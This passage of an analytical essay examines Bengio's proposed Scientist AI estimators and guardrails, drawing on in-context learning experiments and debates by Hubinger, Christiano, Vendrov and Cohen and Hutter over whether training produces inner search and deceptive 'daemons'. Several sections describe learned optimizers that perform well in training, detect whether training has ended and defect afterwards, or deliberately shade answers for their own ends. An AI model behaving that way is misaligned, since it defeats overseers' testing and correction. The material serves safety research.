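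Restricting the form of the context would therefore do more than restricting the subject. Suppose the estimator accepts 10,000 questions, each with ten tick boxes for the evidence. That makes about ten million possible queries, which a lookup table could answer with about $10^{10}$ gates, or 1% of the general procedure. A training run that drew a trillion queries evenly would include each of them about 100,000 times, but it would include almost none of the valve queries. Tick boxes allow some new evidence while keeping the number of possible inputs small enough to train and test on all of them.

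The drawback is that a tick box can only record evidence somebody expected. If the danger comes from a fact with no box, the estimator answers as though nobody had noticed that fact.

### Separate estimators for separate subjects

Designers could also cover a wide range of subjects with many narrow estimators. Whether a minimal circuit would do the same depends on how much the subjects have in common. Suppose a separate circuit for one subject takes $10^{11}$ gates, while a shared learner takes $10^{12}$ gates plus $10^{10}$ for each subject's facts. For 50 subjects, the separate circuits take $5 \times 10^{12}$ gates and the shared design takes $1.5 \times 10^{12}$. The separate circuits take fewer gates only if there are 11 subjects or fewer.

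When developers train the estimators separately, this saving doesn't affect the result, because no training run rewards a procedure for being useful in another. Tree-shaped circuits can't reuse any intermediate results, so they probably have to memorise. Separate estimators can't share results between subjects, but each can still reuse its own and, if its subject is rich enough, develop its own general procedure. Each answer may also take less computation, since only one of the 50 networks has to run.

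Separate training gives some protection against shared faults. Suppose a harm requires wrong answers in five subjects, and one estimator in 100 has the relevant fault. A single estimator that serves all five subjects fails in all of them with probability 0.01. Five independent estimators, one for each subject, all fail with probability $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$. In practice, the estimators would be only partly independent, because they would probably share training data, preprocessing and their developers' blind spots. Separate training gives no protection if one wrong answer is enough to cause the harm.

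Many useful questions also cross subjects. For example, whether a power cut would start a bank run depends on electricity grids, payment systems and how frightened depositors behave. The system could refuse such questions, or it could pass partial answers between estimators, but then whatever combines the answers has to be competent in several subjects.

### Copying a narrow estimator from a broad one

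Narrow estimators trained from scratch would miss out on what a broad system learns from one subject and applies to another. Bengio's 2025 research plan suggested that a broad, non-agentic system could generate examples in a chosen domain, and developers could train a narrow system on them. This is called distillation, and the broad system is called the teacher. Developers could choose the domain so that the narrow system never learned much about persuasion or hacking.

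Distillation replaces the training target. The narrow system's loss is lowest when it matches the teacher, whatever the posterior is. Suppose the posterior probability of some harm is 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.001. Under the logarithmic loss, a narrow system that gave the correct 0.2 would incur an extra loss of

$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.2} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.8} \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}.$$

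Training would therefore push a correct answer towards the teacher's mistake. Even if developers trained 50 narrow systems separately, distilling them all from the same teacher could give them the same fault, and comparing their answers would not reveal it.

Distillation is less likely to pass on faults outside the chosen domain. If the teacher misbehaves only on queries that never occur in the domain, none of the generated examples shows the misbehaviour, so the narrow system can't copy it unless the teacher's ordinary answers carry some trace of it. Distillation is therefore better at filtering out misbehaviour set off by hidden triggers than steady, plausible errors about the subject.

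### Storing the common cases and searching for the rest

A chess program can combine stored tables with search. Researchers have computed and stored perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. These tables take up many terabytes, but a program of a few kilobytes can generate such tables given enough time. A program with limited storage and running time does best to store the most common endings and search in other positions. Stored endings also shorten the search, which can stop when it reaches one. The same design suits many other board games, and a system that had to play many of them would probably learn it once and adapt it to each game.

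An estimator trained on a narrow query distribution could end up with the same structure. Suppose 99.9% of the training weight falls on 100 million common queries and 0.1% on an open-ended range of others. Storing the common answers takes $10^{11}$ gates, a tenth as many as the general procedure, and is worth doing wherever the stored answers are more accurate. The general procedure then handles only the rare queries.

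This would make the estimator look better than it is. A tester who drew 1,000 queries in the same proportions as training would draw about one that the general procedure answers. The measured loss would almost entirely reflect the stored answers, so the general procedure could be poor, or harmful in some situations, with little effect on the average. Concentrating the training weight on a few common queries without refusing the others is a bad compromise, because it leaves the inner search in place and makes it harder to test, since testers would have to draw rare queries deliberately.

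### Why a guardrail needs free contexts

If an estimator only answers a fixed list of queries, its guardrail can also be limited to a fixed list. Each stored answer needs two harm queries, one for releasing it and one for withholding it, so 10,000 answers add 20,000 harm queries.

Bengio and colleagues also let the context of a harm query include a history of earlier queries, since the effect of an answer can depend on what the system has already released. With 10,000 stored answers, the system could already have released any of $2^{9{,}999}$ combinations of the other answers, too many to list. But the designers of a fixed list know every answer in advance, so they can instead ask how much more likely the harm would be if the system released the whole table than if it released nothing. This takes two queries and accounts for many small effects adding up, which checking answers one at a time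 does not.

The Scientist AI's proposed role as a guardrail for other AI systems is different, because the other system may propose any action in any situation. Ten-word descriptions from a vocabulary of 1,000 already allow $10^{30}$ combinations, and the situation would usually take many more words to describe than the action. The situation matters because the same action, such as opening a valve, may be harmless in one case and lethal in another. Even a guardrail for a self-driving car, which can do little more than steer, accelerate and brake, has to account for whatever is happening on the road.

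Designers also can't leave out queries they consider unimportant. Bengio and colleagues require the family of harm queries to include every query whose answer, if released, could change the probability of the harm. Identifying those queries already requires a good model of how the harm might come about. A guardrail that could assess only listed dangers would approve everything else by default, unless its designers had it block every unlisted action, which would make the system it guards nearly useless.

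### What each restriction closes

A harmful answer can come from the posterior itself, from a query that training doesn't cover, or from error that a low average loss allows. The restrictions differ in how many of these sources they rule out.

| Design | Harm in the posterior | Queries that training doesn't cover | Error within the tolerated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, all other queries refused | Open, but designers can leave out dangerous questions | Closed | Closed only by checking answers one by one |
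| Fixed questions with a few tick boxes | Open, with the same remedy | Closed if training visits every combination | Open, but testers can search all of it |
| Narrow subject, free context | Open for that subject | Open | Open, though rare dangers may get more weight |
| Any subject, free context | Open | Open | Open |

For a fixed list, the last column depends on how the designers measure success. If training weights 10,000 queries equally, answering 0.001 on one whose posterior is 0.2 adds 0.88/10,000, or 0.000088 nats, to the average loss. A limit on the average loss could easily allow that error. The designers would have to set a limit for each query. Where nobody can verify an answer independently, they would still depend on the general estimator that produced it.

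Limiting queries to a narrow subject while leaving their contexts unrestricted helps mainly by giving errors on that subject more weight in training. If this raises the share of queries about a certain danger from one in a million to one in a thousand, the same error adds 0.00088 nats to the average loss instead of 0.00000088. The estimator is then much less likely to keep that error after training, provided the designers chose the subject with that danger in mind. The contexts can still contain more learning problems than any table could store, so Hubinger's argument applies to this estimator as it does to one that answers any query.

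## Evidence on whether estimators trained on diverse tasks learn a general procedure

An estimator that accepts arbitrary contexts can't store all its answers, so it has to compute most of them when the query arrives. It may learn from its context, so that solved examples in a query change its answer. It may search, comparing candidate rules and running one that fits. It may also have aims of its own. These three properties don't have to occur together. Laplace's formula learns without searching, and a chess program searches without aims of its own, because its designers chose its goal.

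Hubinger's argument depends on both learning and search. Researchers have tested learning from context in great detail but have tested search much less directly, and none of the experiments described here tests for aims. Nearly all of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

### From stored tasks to a general method

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on simple prediction tasks, each defined by eight hidden weights. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and an output equal to their weighted sum plus noise. It predicts each output from that example's inputs and the examples before it. The researchers drew the weights for a fixed number of tasks from a normal distribution and trained the network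 on 128 million sequences, all from those tasks.

The network was compared with two exact Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor gives equal prior probability to every training task and none to any other, so no predictor can have a lower training loss. The general predictor, ridge regression, uses a Gaussian prior over all possible weights.

Suppose there is only one weight, which is 1 in one training task and −1 in the other. The context has a single example, with input 1 and output 0.5, and the noise has a variance of 0.25, as in the experiment. The memorising predictor gives the weight 1 a probability close to 1 and predicts an output of 0.96 for the next input of 1. Ridge regression also allows all the weights in between and predicts 0.40.

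With up to 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the memorising predictor, doing very well on tasks from training and badly on new ones. With more tasks it began to depart from that predictor, and its behaviour changed qualitatively somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More examples of each task made the network more like the memorising predictor below that range, but more like ridge regression above it. Above the range, it also solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does.

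The number of training tasks needed for the switch rose only from roughly 16,000 to 33,000 to 66,000 as the number of weights went from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. So the network didn't need training tasks near every task it might later face.

Other experiments and models give similar results. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard et al., 2025) reports a similar transition in nonlinear regression. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) derives conditions under which diverse training lets a network handle tasks that had zero probability in training. In the mathematical model of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 training tasks and falls steadily with 100.

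### A departure from the exact posterior

For a posterior estimator, the most important result from Raventós and colleagues is that their network's predictions ended up close to those of ridge regression, even though memorising the training tasks would have given a lower training loss. With 32,768 tasks, the memorising predictor is still the exact posterior for the distribution the network trains on.

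To check whether the network had not trained for long enough, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network on about a billion sequences, four times as many as before, and the threshold did not change. To check whether the network was memorising the training tasks imprecisely, they compared it with a predictor that replaced each stored task with a small cluster of similar tasks. Even with the best cluster size, this predictor did worse than the network on new tasks.

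The safety case for the Scientist AI relies on a loss that only the posterior minimises. These experiments had such a loss, but training led to a different estimator. That estimator was useful here because ridge regression is the exact posterior for the process that generated the tasks. If developers draw a fresh theory from the prior for every training example, the posterior for the training tasks is the same as the posterior for the process that generated them, and the problem does not arise. If they draw repeatedly from a fixed pool, such as the theories that scientists have already proposed, the network may answer as though the pool were a sample from something broader. In the one-weight example, the two answers are 0.96 and 0.40.

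Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute that the departure is permanent. In their experiments, networks trained on many tasks still moved slowly towards the memorising predictor as training went on. Part of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. Raventós and colleagues measured the network's distance to ridge regression, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues used a task about drawing balls from urns and measured which of the two predictors the network was closer to. With many training tasks the two predictors nearly agree, so a network can approach both and still drift slightly towards memorising.

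### Fit, complexity and timing

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off. They treat the network's output as a weighted mixture of the two predictors. The log-odds in favour of the memorising one are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is how much larger its complexity penalty is. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the networks' outputs.

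Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As $N$ grows, the memorising predictor's better fit matters more. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the complexity term is 20 and $\gamma\Delta L$ is 0.1, memorising takes over when $\sqrt{N}$ reaches 200, after 40,000 steps. If more training tasks double the complexity term and halve the advantage in loss, it takes over when $\sqrt{N}$ reaches 800, after 640,000 steps, which may be longer than any actual training run.

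With only three fitted numbers for each setting, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, explaining 97% of the variation on average in regression. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge two limits. They chose settings in which two predictors explain nearly everything, and they estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data with ordinary compression software.

Their measure is therefore a description length, which corresponds to a simplicity prior rather than a preference for small circuits. These experiments can't easily tell the two apart, because each extra task the memorising predictor stores makes it longer to write down and also adds computation.

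Whether a transformer uses a general procedure can also depend on how long it trains. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer to predict sequences that jump between ten states. Each task was a chain with its own jump probabilities. With fewer than about 94 training chains, the network never learned the best general method. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000, it learned that method but later switched to memorising. Above 7,000, it should keep the general method indefinitely.

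Gibson and colleagues traced the lower threshold to competition between two groups of connections in the network. Whichever group predicts better early in training gains more influence over the output, and the other then receives weaker corrections and learns more slowly. When they slowed learning of the general method without changing the network's architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the memorising group an advantage by giving it the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. At 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different methods.

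### Networks trained to output posteriors

The existing systems most similar to the proposed estimator are prior-data fitted networks, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021. As *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes, developers draw a task from a prior, generate a dataset from it, and train the network to predict a label from the rest of the data. They generate new data for every batch, so the network has no fixed set of tasks to memorise.

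Developers can train a network to give the posterior answer without computing it themselves. In the coin example from the start, they would draw a fair coin 80% of the time and a biased one 20% of the time, toss it twice, and ask the network for the second result given the first. When the first toss lands heads, the second lands heads 62% of the time, so the network gets the lowest average loss by giving the posterior answer, 0.62.

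TabPFN applies this method to tables of data, such as spreadsheets. Hollmann and colleagues published a version of it in *Nature* in 2025. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), that version was trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets generated from random systems of causes and effects. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the original TabPFN could handle about 1,000 rows, and that later versions could handle 10,000 and then 50,000.

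*TabPFN-3* (2026) reports results on tables of up to a million rows. In a single pass, the network beat every other model on a standard benchmark, including models tuned for each dataset. It was trained only on synthetic data, so its success on real tables is strong evidence that a network can learn from its context by a general procedure.

Whether such networks match the posterior is less certain. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) notes that the concrete evidence comes mainly from Müller and colleagues, who compared small networks with exact or carefully sampled posteriors. The exact posterior can't be computed for TabPFN's much richer prior, and good predictions on real tables don't show that TabPFN matches this posterior, because a network can predict well without doing so.

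Researchers can check an estimator's forecasts without knowing the posterior, because a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make after the next observation. In the coin example, the forecast is 0.62. It rises to 0.68 if the next toss lands heads and falls to 0.53 if it lands tails, and the average, 0.62 × 0.68 + 0.38 × 0.53, is again 0.62. In a 2024 test, large language models broke this rule. That result doesn't directly apply to a Scientist AI estimator, because developers don't train large language models on data drawn from a known prior, but researchers could run the same check on one.

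Tests on small problems with known posteriors are encouraging. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small transformers came within about 0.001 bits of the exact posterior on problems with too many cases to memorise. Its companion paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), gives a looser bound of 0.05 bits.

All of this holds for data that resemble draws from the training prior. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) stresses that TabPFN's behaviour depends on this resemblance, and that there is no general theoretical guarantee once the tasks change.

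### What the networks compute

A network can match a posterior over many hypotheses without evaluating any of them individually. Suppose it must infer a hidden one-to-one pairing between ten items and ten others, out of about 3.6 million possible pairings. After four pairs appear in the context, the partner of a fifth item is equally likely to be any of the remaining six. A circuit can compute this distribution by excluding the four partners already used.

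Gibson and colleagues found something similar when they traced the connections in their transformer. In the general method, the network looks back through the sequence for earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. This is counting, much like Laplace's formula. Only the memorising method resembles a comparison of hypotheses. In that method, the network summarises the whole sequence, uses the summary to identify which stored chain the sequence comes from, and predicts from that chain. When the researchers replaced the summary with one from a different chain, the network predicted as if it were seeing that other chain. In this experiment, the network therefore learned its general procedure without learning to search.

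Results on regression give more support to the idea that the network contains an optimizer. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises 2023 studies by von Oswald and colleagues and by Akyürek and colleagues, which found that transformers trained on regression closely approximate gradient descent on the examples in their context. Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error.

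Suppose the context has two examples, in which input 1 gives output 2 and input 2 gives output 4. A model predicts each output by multiplying the input by a weight, which starts at 0. Each step multiplies each example's error by its input, adds the results, and moves the weight by a tenth of the total. The first step gives a weight of 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The next two give 1.5 and 1.75, and the weight approaches the correct value of 2. One layer of a simplified transformer can perform a step like this because a layer is good at adding up contributions from every example. Stacking layers gives more steps.

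*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) reviews later evidence that transformers can also implement faster methods, which use curvature information, and can choose among several learning algorithms depending on the context. Many of these results are constructions, which prove that some setting of the weights would run the algorithm. Raventós and colleagues cautioned that researchers still had to show that trained networks match these constructions.

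There is some evidence that transformers don't closely match gradient descent. One study, cited in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), altered examples in the context to cause wrong predictions. If a transformer ran ordinary gradient descent, the same alterations should usually cause errors in both. They transferred poorly between transformers and gradient descent, and also between transformers trained from different random starts.

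Little is known about the larger networks. According to *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026), it is an open question where these networks represent Bayesian quantities and whether those quantities affect their predictions.

Even a transformer that runs gradient descent in its layers would be a mild case of what worries Hubinger. It fits his argument because it finds a rule from the context and then applies it. But the rules in these experiments only compute weighted sums, so they can't detect whether training is still going on. A harmful rule is possible only if the network searches over something much richer, closer to general programs.

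### Whether search is the cheapest computation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual argument that training favours inner search. A network needs less space to store a method for finding a complicated policy than to store the policy itself, so if training favours compact algorithms, it should favour search.

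Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that compact programs can be very slow. An extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is among the shortest sorting programs, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so any computation it uses to evaluate candidates it then rejects is unavailable for computing a good answer directly. Vendrov expects training to produce something more like a loose collection of heuristics.

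The regression task fits this argument. With 15 earlier examples, comparing one stored task against the context takes 135 multiplications, so comparing all 32,768 takes about 4.4 million. Ridge regression solves a small set of equations in about 1,300 steps, without comparing any stored tasks, and the networks moved towards it.

A commenter asked how Vendrov's argument fits with *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* Vendrov replied that the two were mostly compatible. Hubinger had shown what follows if search is the most efficient way to solve some tasks, and Vendrov denied that this condition holds for modern tasks and networks. Hubinger was also asking whether a penalty on computation could rule out deception altogether, while Vendrov was asking what training produces by default.

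Vendrov and Hubinger also meant different things by search. Vendrov counts a process as search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates before choosing one, so five steps of gradient descent would barely qualify. Hubinger's argument covers any learning procedure that finds a policy for the task and runs it. By that definition, the networks that approximate gradient descent do search.

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argued in *What's General-Purpose Search* that efficient search rarely works by trying complete plans. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, and then picks a shop near where they will already be. People also simplify hard problems by ignoring some constraints and using the answer as a guide. For example, a route planner can ignore the roads and use straight-line distance to decide which routes to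 explore first. These methods work on many kinds of problems, so a network that faces many kinds can use one mechanism often.

Vendrov accepted much of this and wrote that it had made him substantially more inclined to expect efficient inner search of this kind. He still rejected the argument from compactness, reasoning that if training found compact programs, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In 2022 they could shrink such models by a factor of only about 2 before performance fell sharply. Another commenter replied that a network with half of its parameters free to vary would already be fairly compact.

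Vendrov also made an exception for problems with few regularities, such as random mazes, where heuristics don't help and search may work better. An estimator that answers any query will face some problems like that, such as predicting how a player will act in an unfamiliar game or whether a proof of some statement exists. So even if Vendrov is right about most queries, the estimator could use heuristics for those and search for the rest. Whether it learns to search would depend on how much weight the difficult queries carry in the loss.

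### How gradient training differs from choosing the smallest circuit

Gradient training minimises the loss of a network whose size and running time are fixed, whereas a search for a minimal circuit minimises size at a fixed level of performance. The transformer in the regression experiment performs the same number of multiplications whether it memorises or generalises, so an inefficient method is a disadvantage only if it takes up capacity that the network could use to reduce the loss.

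In the regression case, if we use the number of multiplications as a rough measure of circuit size, ridge regression becomes smaller than the memorising predictor at about ten tasks. A search for the smallest circuit that did as well as ridge regression would therefore stop storing tasks at about that point. The trained network still matched the memorising predictor at 64 tasks, because it had room for the extra computation and memorising gave a lower loss.

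Developers often use weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights during training. Raventós and colleagues found that with stronger weight decay, networks learned the general method from fewer training tasks, although their predictions were worse. Enlarging a small network raised the number of tasks needed. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, as if complexity were penalised less. Larger networks therefore end up further from the minimal circuit, at least when the set of training tasks is fixed. An estimator trained on fresh queries, like TabPFN, has no fixed set to memorise, so it must learn from its context whatever its size.

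The slack also weakens Christiano's hope that selection for efficiency would remove a check on whether the system is still in training, because a network with computation to spare is under little pressure to lose such a check. It is also under less pressure to drop the checks for rare dangers that a minimal circuit would leave out to save gates.

Fixed running time limits the kind of search a network can do in one pass. Vendrov imagined a network that runs 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million operations in each. It could compare thousands of candidates in parallel, but it couldn't search through 1,000 candidates if each depended on the result of the one before. More passes, such as those the Scientist AI makes with its Explainer, allow longer sequential searches.

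In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger said that researchers have a poor understanding of which solutions gradient training tends to produce, and described two possibilities. The result might depend heavily on the order in which a network acquires its abilities, or similar training runs might all reach much the same simple solution. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the second. The race that Gibson and colleagues observed is a clear case of the first, though only near the threshold.

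Hubinger's evidence for the second possibility included work by Mingard and colleagues. They compared how often gradient descent produces a given network with how often one would find it by drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that perform well, and found similar frequencies. This gives some support to Bengio and colleagues' assumption that training raises the share of dangerous estimators only by a small factor. However, Mingard and colleagues compared whole networks on ordinary tasks and did not look at the rare, dangerous ones that the safety theorem has to bound.

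## How a general procedure could come to have aims of its own

Learning and search don't by themselves give a network aims, and even the guardrail that approved 10,000 damaging replies did so by mistake. A system with aims of its own chooses outputs whose effects serve goals its designers did not set, so its errors could change whenever somebody starts checking for them. Researchers disagree about whether training a predictor could produce such a system, and have described several ways it might.

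### Simple programs with arbitrary goals

Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that a strong preference for short programs would tend to select optimizers with the wrong goal. A short program can state a simple goal and a method of searching for actions that achieve it, and the search can then use an enormous amount of computation. For a hard enough task, the shortest program that succeeds is probably an optimizer like this. Its goal needn't match the designers', because an optimizer that has worked out that it is in training can perform well in order to be selected. Most possible goals, especially very simple ones, differ from what the designers want, so the shortest successful program probably has a harmful goal.

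Minimal circuits have the same problem because a fast inner search tends to find simple rules, so their safety depends on the safety of simple programs. Hubinger cautions that the argument about short programs doesn't straightforwardly apply to real machine learning systems.

In 2016 Christiano made the best-known argument that a simplicity prior is dangerous in itself, and Mark Xu restated it in 2020. A predictor that weights every program by its length also considers programs that simulate universes with intelligent inhabitants. The inhabitants may suspect that such a predictor exists and broadcast data that look like observations from a world they would like to influence. If a broadcast matches everything the predictor has seen, the program that simulates them gains weight, and the inhabitants can then insert misleading predictions.

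Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, compare this with a hypothesis that leaves the inhabitants out. The inhabitants would have to sample from some distribution over important worlds, and a program could sample from the same distribution directly. Both hypotheses need the same number of extra bits to single out Earth and the place on Earth where the data come from. The dispute is therefore about whether the distribution takes fewer bits to describe than a universe whose inhabitants would choose it.

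Suppose the distribution takes 300 bits to describe. If the universe takes 340, the hypothesis with inhabitants gets about a trillionth of its rival's weight, and if the universe takes 260, it gets about a trillion times its rival's weight. Cohen and Hutter expect the universe to take more bits than the distribution, because intelligence alone doesn't lead anyone to attempt such a broadcast. The inhabitants would also have to ignore the resources it would use and their inability to check whether it worked. If their hypothesis were simpler, people ought to explain their own observations the same way.

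The inner search of a network that answers in one pass can't simulate a universe, so the broadcast argument is a worry about the posterior that training targets. Hubinger's version, which involves a short program with a goal, is the one that could affect the inner search.

The strongest objection to Hubinger's version comes from a 2022 forum post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*. Its author compares an honest program, which stores a description of what training rewards, with a deceptive one that stores only its own simple goal. The deceptive program is shorter, but each time it runs it has to work out that it should play along and what playing along requires. A third program stores both the description and a test for whether training has ended. With made-up numbers, the comparison looks like this:

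| Program | Bits | Steps | Total cost if one bit is worth 1,000 steps | Total cost if one bit is worth 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,050 | 100,000 | 1,150 | 2,050 |
| Deceptive, works out the task each time | 1,000 | 110,000 | 1,110 | 2,100 |
| Deceptive, tests whether training has ended | 1,060 | 100,100 | 1,160 | 2,061 |

The program with the test always loses to the honest one. The program that works out the task each time wins only if each step counts little against a program compared with each bit. The post's author thinks storing a fact usually counts less against a program than rediscovering it, since a search has to consider wrong candidates too, but calls this intuition vague. The author suggests giving a network little running time at first and adding more only until it performs well. This stops working if the network has memory between tasks, because it could then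 work out its plan once and reuse it. The Scientist AI's estimator keeps no such memory.

The objection is much weaker inside an inner search. If the search tries programs in order of length, each extra bit roughly doubles the number of candidates, so the 50 bits that the deceptive program saves matter far more than 10,000 steps. The post's author doubts that such nested searches would arise, because the outer search could probably have found the inner one's strategy with a little more effort. The doubling also doesn't apply to a search that adjusts a rule step by step, as gradient descent does.

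All of these comparisons assume that something in training acts like a count of bits. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023), Joe Carlsmith finds that such discussions are often vague about what simplicity means and how gradient training selects for it. Other critics point out that deep learning doesn't choose among programs of different lengths.

### Predictors that model a person

An estimator that answers questions about people may need an internal model of how they think. One commenter on Christiano's *Open question* imagined a circuit that predicts what Christiano would answer after thinking for n steps, for any n up to a limit.

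Suppose the limit on n is ten and simulating one step takes a million gates. One design chains ten simulators and adds a selector that outputs the answer from step n. For a 100-bit answer, the selector takes about 2,700 gates. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always outputs the answer from step ten.

Normally this circuit would be wrong whenever n is less than ten. But suppose Christiano knows n and has decided that, on any question that might come up in training, he will settle on an answer by step n and repeat it until step ten. The smaller circuit then makes no mistakes in training. If the simulated Christiano recognises a question that training would never include, he can use the remaining steps to choose an answer that serves his own aims, and the circuit outputs it.

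Another commenter asked why the circuit couldn't run just one step, since Christiano's answer doesn't change after that. A one-step circuit would be ten times smaller, and it defeats the example if every answer is ready after one step, but it doesn't work if some training questions need all ten. Removing only the part of Christiano that recognises training questions may not work either, because in a simulated brain the same parts may contribute to ordinary answers.

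The example requires a person who already intends to exploit predictors and can tell which questions those predictors train on. Few people fit that description, but an estimator may also have to predict other AI systems.

The game example under the same post has an opponent with this intention. Suppose a player trains a circuit to predict the opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors, and the stakes are low for 100 games and then rise. The opponent plays rock 100 times, which teaches the player to answer with paper, and then switches to scissors. The smallest circuit that fits the first 100 games always outputs "rock" and contains no agent. In a richer game, where the opponent's early moves depend on the position, the circuit would have to reproduce the opponent's search for a strategy whose best reply is easy to punish, but it would still fail once the games changed.

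A posterior would do better here. Suppose the prior gives a 10% chance that the opponent is setting a trap, and that a trap would mean scissors in game 101. The first 100 games fit both hypotheses equally well, so the posterior probability of scissors in game 101 is still 10%. If losing that game is 20 times as bad as winning it is good, paper has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1, and the player should choose something else. The minimal circuit leaves out the trap hypothesis because that hypothesis never changes a prediction in the first 100 games.

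Leaving out details can also make the modelled agent more capable than the real one. Suppose a chess player makes a random blunder on one move in 20. A circuit that only has to predict the player's move 90% of the time can ignore the blunders, so it models a stronger player. Cohen and Hutter discuss a related argument by David Krueger, that "achieve this goal" may be a simpler description of someone's behaviour than "achieve it as a human would". They reply that a good predictor has to fit all of its data, and no human has ever pursued a goal by taking over the world. An estimator also has to report probabilities, so ignoring the chess player's blunders would make it less accurate.

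### Why modelling an agent is not being one

Cohen and Hutter give the clearest reason why a planner inside a predictor needn't be dangerous. A planner needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what they do. Its output is a plan, which changes nothing until something carries it out. If the planner is asked how to manufacture computers by typing emails and using a bank account, it returns a list of keystrokes, but no emails are sent. A plan would act on the world directly only if the planner's possible actions were writing values into the memory it runs on, and predicting people gives no reason to ask for such a plan.

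Christiano's simulated self is an exception, because his reply goes straight to the output. The Scientist AI limits this kind of influence by separating what people say from what is true. For every claim recorded in the data, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to consider "the claim is true" as a separate unobserved statement. If asked whether a bridge is safe, the estimator should use an engineer's words as evidence instead of repeating them. If asked what the engineer would say, its answer still passes on the engineer's choice of words.

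### Goals that stop matching accuracy

Christiano's upstream daemon pursues something that leads to good predictions in training. In an estimator, such a daemon might be an internal search that adjusts intermediate conclusions until they agree with one another. Conclusions that agree tend to be accurate where there are plenty of data, because the data rule out most sets of conclusions that are consistent but false. On a question about an unprecedented danger, the search might reach agreement by ignoring the danger.

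Christiano thought wide testing would catch most failures like this, but he understood others to expect upstream daemons to become downstream ones as they improve. In one commenter's account, the search infers that training will remove it if it visibly pursues its own goal, so it predicts well to survive, passes every test and changes its behaviour after release. Another thought the goal needn't change, because pursuing the same goal harder can be enough to stop it from producing accurate predictions.

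Christiano suggested handling triggers that testers can't produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, by finding the part of the model that checks for the trigger and seeing what the model would do if the check passed.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a predictor is unlikely to produce a downstream daemon. An internal agent that directs computation only needs to know how its choices affect the prediction. Also modeling how those choices affect the world afterwards would add complexity without improving the prediction. Even a detailed model of Earth doesn't provide this information, because it includes what the agent actually does but not what would follow from each alternative.

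This argument is weaker for the Scientist AI, because its guardrail requires the estimator to learn the effects of its own answers. An internal agent would still need to connect its choices to those answers, but that adds much less than learning the effects from scratch would.

In their other argument, they apply Christiano's point about removable gates to gradient training and conclude that a downstream daemon couldn't protect itself. During training, the daemon only approves predictions that another part of the network computes, so training can put the daemon's parameters to better use, for example by having them look for exceptions to the prediction. The daemon can't prevent this by choosing its answers, because only one answer is acceptable and each update changes many parameters.

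Cohen and Hutter don't consider this conclusive, because the two parts may share parameters. Even then, they expect the daemon to decay, much as a network trained on images and sounds would gradually get worse at sounds if it were trained only on images. But if an inner search builds a new rule for each query, that rule has no parameters of its own, so training can change it only by changing the search.

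### Whether selecting small circuits causes the harm

Christiano later asked whether the search for minimal circuits ever produces deceptive behaviour itself, or whether something else is always responsible. In the selector example, the search is directly responsible, because keeping 2,700 more gates would prevent the harm. In the rock-paper-scissors example it contributes little, because a much larger network trained only on the first 100 games would probably predict rock in the next one too.

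Hubinger's argument falls in between. The minimal circuit searches for a good policy as well as it can, and the harm comes from the policy that is easiest to find. Hubinger notes in a footnote that the learned search might be the problem even if its goal is right, whereas the usual worry is about the learned goal.

The stopping rule can also leave room for harm. One commenter supposed that the best system without a daemon answers 97% of questions correctly, while a daemon could answer 99%. The daemon could answer 98% correctly and use the other 1% for its own ends. Selecting the smallest circuit that scores above 97% would allow this if the daemon's circuit were smaller than its rivals, but training that kept reducing the error would push against it. The commenter added that competition between several daemons would push each towards 99%. Another reader expected even a single daemon to give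 its best answers until it had a chance to defect.

### How far the case for imitation carries over

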